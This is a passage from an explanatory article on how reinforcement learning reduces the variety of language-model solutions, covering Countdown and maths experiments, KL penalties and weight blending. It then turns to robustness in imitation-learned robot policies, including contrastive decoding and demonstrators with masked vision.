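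In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO generated 320 answers to each of 150 new problems. Between training steps 50 and 275, the chance that a single answer was correct rose from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent. The share of all valid solutions that appeared among the 320 answers fell from 33.7 to 11.1 per cent, and fell by about half even on problems the model could solve at both stages.

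Next, Zhou and Li gave the model only the first number and operation of an answer, such as "4 ×", and had it write the rest. From these openings, the model completed a valid solution 11.3 per cent of the time at step 50 and 21.2 per cent at step 275. Without the supplied opening, the model at step 275 reached a valid solution of the chosen kind only 1.8 per cent of the time. Twenty-eight openings that the model had used at step 50 never appeared in 320 answers at step 275. When given these openings at step 275, it succeeded 52.9 per cent of the time, about the same as at step 50.

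So the model could still finish these solutions, though it no longer tended to start them. This is evidence against simply applying the earlier explanation, that the policy lacks competence off its usual path. The pendulum agent, by contrast, lost the ability to swing in the direction it had stopped using. The difference may be that only 6 to 10 tokens remain after a Countdown opening, and they require the same arithmetic that the model practises on the solutions it usually produces.

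Zhou and Li gave a trained model first calculations that its starting model had used on ordinary maths problems but that the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85.0 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 71.3 per cent on MATH500. They also found that it carried out the remaining steps less reliably as the number of steps grew.

These tests measure skill on unused routes, which is only part of robustness. The supplied openings were all valid, whereas a real disturbance might be a false statement in the prompt or a mistake halfway through the answer. Zhou and Li came closer to this in a small experiment on 32 problems that the model had lost by step 275, where they inserted openings into its own failed attempts. With an opening that could not lead to a solution, the model found a valid answer 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.7 per cent with nothing inserted.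 This suggests that a bad start does some harm, but without the same test at step 50 we can't tell whether training made the model worse at recovering.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. The agent might therefore have become less able to cope with a search engine that returned an error or listed its results in a new format, but lower entropy doesn't prove this. A tester could check by giving copies of the agent from early and late in training the same tasks, with and without such a change, and seeing whether the change reduces the later copy's performance more.

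### Learning from examples and staying near the starting model

How much variety a model loses depends on the training method, and reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a loss. Zhou and Li also trained a model on worked Countdown solutions by *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. It solved 33.3 per cent of problems on one attempt, and its answers covered 70.9 per cent of the valid solutions. The comparable model trained with GRPO solved 42.9 per cent of problems but covered only 26.8 per cent of the solutions.

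The variety of the examples explains part of this difference. The fine-tuned model covered 47.1 per cent of valid solutions when trained on one worked solution per problem, and 76.6 per cent when trained on eight. Someone has to supply the extra solutions, which is easy in Countdown but not in most tasks. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning let it solve more problems than before, even when many attempts were allowed.

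Starting reinforcement learning from a model that gives more varied answers may also help. The table shows Zhou and Li's results, averaged over six maths tests. The last column is the entropy of the first calculation in an answer, which is higher when the model begins its answers in more varied ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts | Entropy of first calculation |
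|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, starting model | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3 after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

Reinforcement learning cut Qwen2.5's entropy by 30 per cent. OLMo-3 improved more between fine-tuning and the final stage, yet kept nearly all of its variety. One school maths problem gives the number of cookies a baker has left and asks how many he baked the previous year. The Qwen2.5 starting model sometimes worked backwards from the number left. After reinforcement learning, it nearly always set up the same equation and never worked backwards in 64 attempts. OLMo-3 still used both methods at the end of its training and got all 64 answers right. The two families also differ in their pretraining and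 data, so the comparison can't show that the earlier training stages preserved OLMo-3's variety.

A common view is that fine-tuning on examples makes a model memorize while reinforcement learning helps it generalize. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* suggests that a minority of high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads probability across many possible continuations, may help explain this difference. The Countdown results don't contradict the common view, because a model can produce fewer kinds of solutions to familiar problems and still adapt better when the rules change.

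Reinforcement learning may also disturb a pretrained model less, because it trains on answers the model wrote itself. Examples from elsewhere can include text the model would almost never write, and matching them may require larger changes to its weights. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that on two competition problems, the starting model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers. If training mostly shifts probability among answers that were already likely, it may leave the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact. But such training also adds few new solutions to the data.

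Engineers can try to limit how far the model drifts during training by penalizing the KL divergence between its current probabilities and those of the starting model. This penalty has not reliably preserved variety. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

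Such a penalty can be weak. Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers equal probability, and the trained model always picks the same one. The KL divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Yue and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty stays small even when an answer disappears completely, because it averages over the answers the trained model still gives.

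Returning part of the network to an earlier state worked better in Countdown. Zhou and Li blended the weights of layers 20 to 28 at step 275 with those from step 50. The share of valid solutions in 64 answers rose from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. Prompting the model to use a different method had little effect. Drawing half the answers from the step-50 model raised the share to 21.1 per cent, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 27.8 to 16.1 per cent.

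### Robot models that copy demonstrations

Broad data don't guarantee robustness in robots either. In *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined OpenVLA, which combines a pretrained language model and image encoders and learned to control robots by imitating recorded demonstrations. In one scene with a drawer, moving the light reduced the accuracy of OpenVLA's predicted actions by 36 per cent, and moving the drawer's handle reduced it by 32 per cent.

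The right movement doesn't depend on where the light is, so a competent policy should have lost very little when the light moved. When the handle moves, the robot does need to move slightly differently. Both figures concern predicted actions in a single scene, so they don't show how often the robot would fail at the task or whether it could recover.

OpenVLA learned from recordings and never explored, so the end of exploration can't have caused its brittleness. Wu and colleagues attribute it to false correlations in the demonstrations, where irrelevant features such as the background happen to coincide with certain actions. This resembles policy confounding, except that the correlations can come from how people arranged the scenes as well as from how the demonstrators behaved.

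Wu and colleagues reduced the problem without any further training. Their method runs the policy twice, once on the real image and once on a copy with the target object removed. It then favours actions that become more likely when the object is visible:

π*(a) ∝ π(a | image) × [π(a | image) / π(a | image without object)]^α,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. With the object removed, these become 0.8 and 0.2, so the preference for "left" must come from the background. With α = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.36 for "left" and 0.64 for "right".

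This raised OpenVLA's average success rate over nine simulated tasks from 16.8 to 25.3 per cent. For π₀, a stronger robot model, the rate rose from 63.9 to 69.6 per cent. The policies evidently had useful information about the objects that they were not fully using, so missing data can't be the only reason they failed. More varied training scenes might still have taught them to use it.

An external monitor can limit the damage when a policy fails. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed monitors that check for erratic behaviour or a lack of progress, without needing examples of past failures. These monitors can alert an operator to stop the robot, but they don't enable the policy to recover.

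### Demonstrators who could not see the answer

People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually know exactly what to do, so their recordings contain few mistakes and little exploration. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of what the demonstrators could see, so they had to explore to finish the task. The recordings kept the full images, so the policy still trained on complete information.

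In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to insert shaped pegs into matching holes. "Blindfolded" demonstrators saw the camera images with the hole masked out, so they had to try different positions and angles. The researchers trained policies on a square and a star, then tested them on those shapes and two new ones, a plus sign and an ellipse. They also tried hiding information by adding random noise to the whole image. Only the policy's image encoder was pretrained, on ordinary photographs.

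| What the demonstrator saw | Successful demonstrations | State entropy | Square | Star | Plus | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 3.17 | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Image with mild noise | 96% | 3.26 | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Image with strong noise | 95% | 3.39 | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Image with very strong noise | 58% | 3.46 | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Image with the hole masked out | 100% | 3.52 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

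Masking the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one attempt in five to nearly every attempt. It also helped with the square and the star, where the policy needed no new skill. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that ordinary demonstrations didn't prepare the robot for small variations in lighting and control, while the blindfolded ones showed it how to keep searching when the peg didn't go in. Both policies used the same algorithm and network, so the result is good evidence that broader data can prevent failures. But a new shape is a new task, and the researchers didn't push the arm to test the policies.

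As the noise grew stronger, the demonstrations kept getting more varied, as measured by state entropy, but the robot succeeded less often because the demonstrators were increasingly guessing. Masking the hole produced even more variety, and the demonstrators still succeeded every time. The useful recordings seem to be those that show a search ending in success.

Zisselman and colleagues used a maze game to check whether longer demonstrations alone could explain the benefit. Blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings, so they took more steps to reach the goal. To match the total number of steps, the researchers trained one policy on 2,000 blindfolded games and another on 4,600 ordinary games. The policy trained on ordinary games still overfitted to the training mazes and did worse on new ones than the other policy.

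They also proved a bound on how far the copied policy can fall short of the best policy for each task. The part of the bound that concerns new tasks grows in proportion to

√(I / m),

where I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions depend on information about the particular task, and m is the number of different tasks in the demonstrations. Cutting I to a quarter would reduce this part as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The proof assumes a finite number of possible actions, so it applies to the maze but not directly to the robot arm, which can move by any amount.

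The designer has to choose what to hide from the demonstrator for each task. If the demonstrator can still see enough to go straight to the goal, the recordings will contain little exploration. If they see too little, they may move almost at random and give the policy nothing useful to copy.
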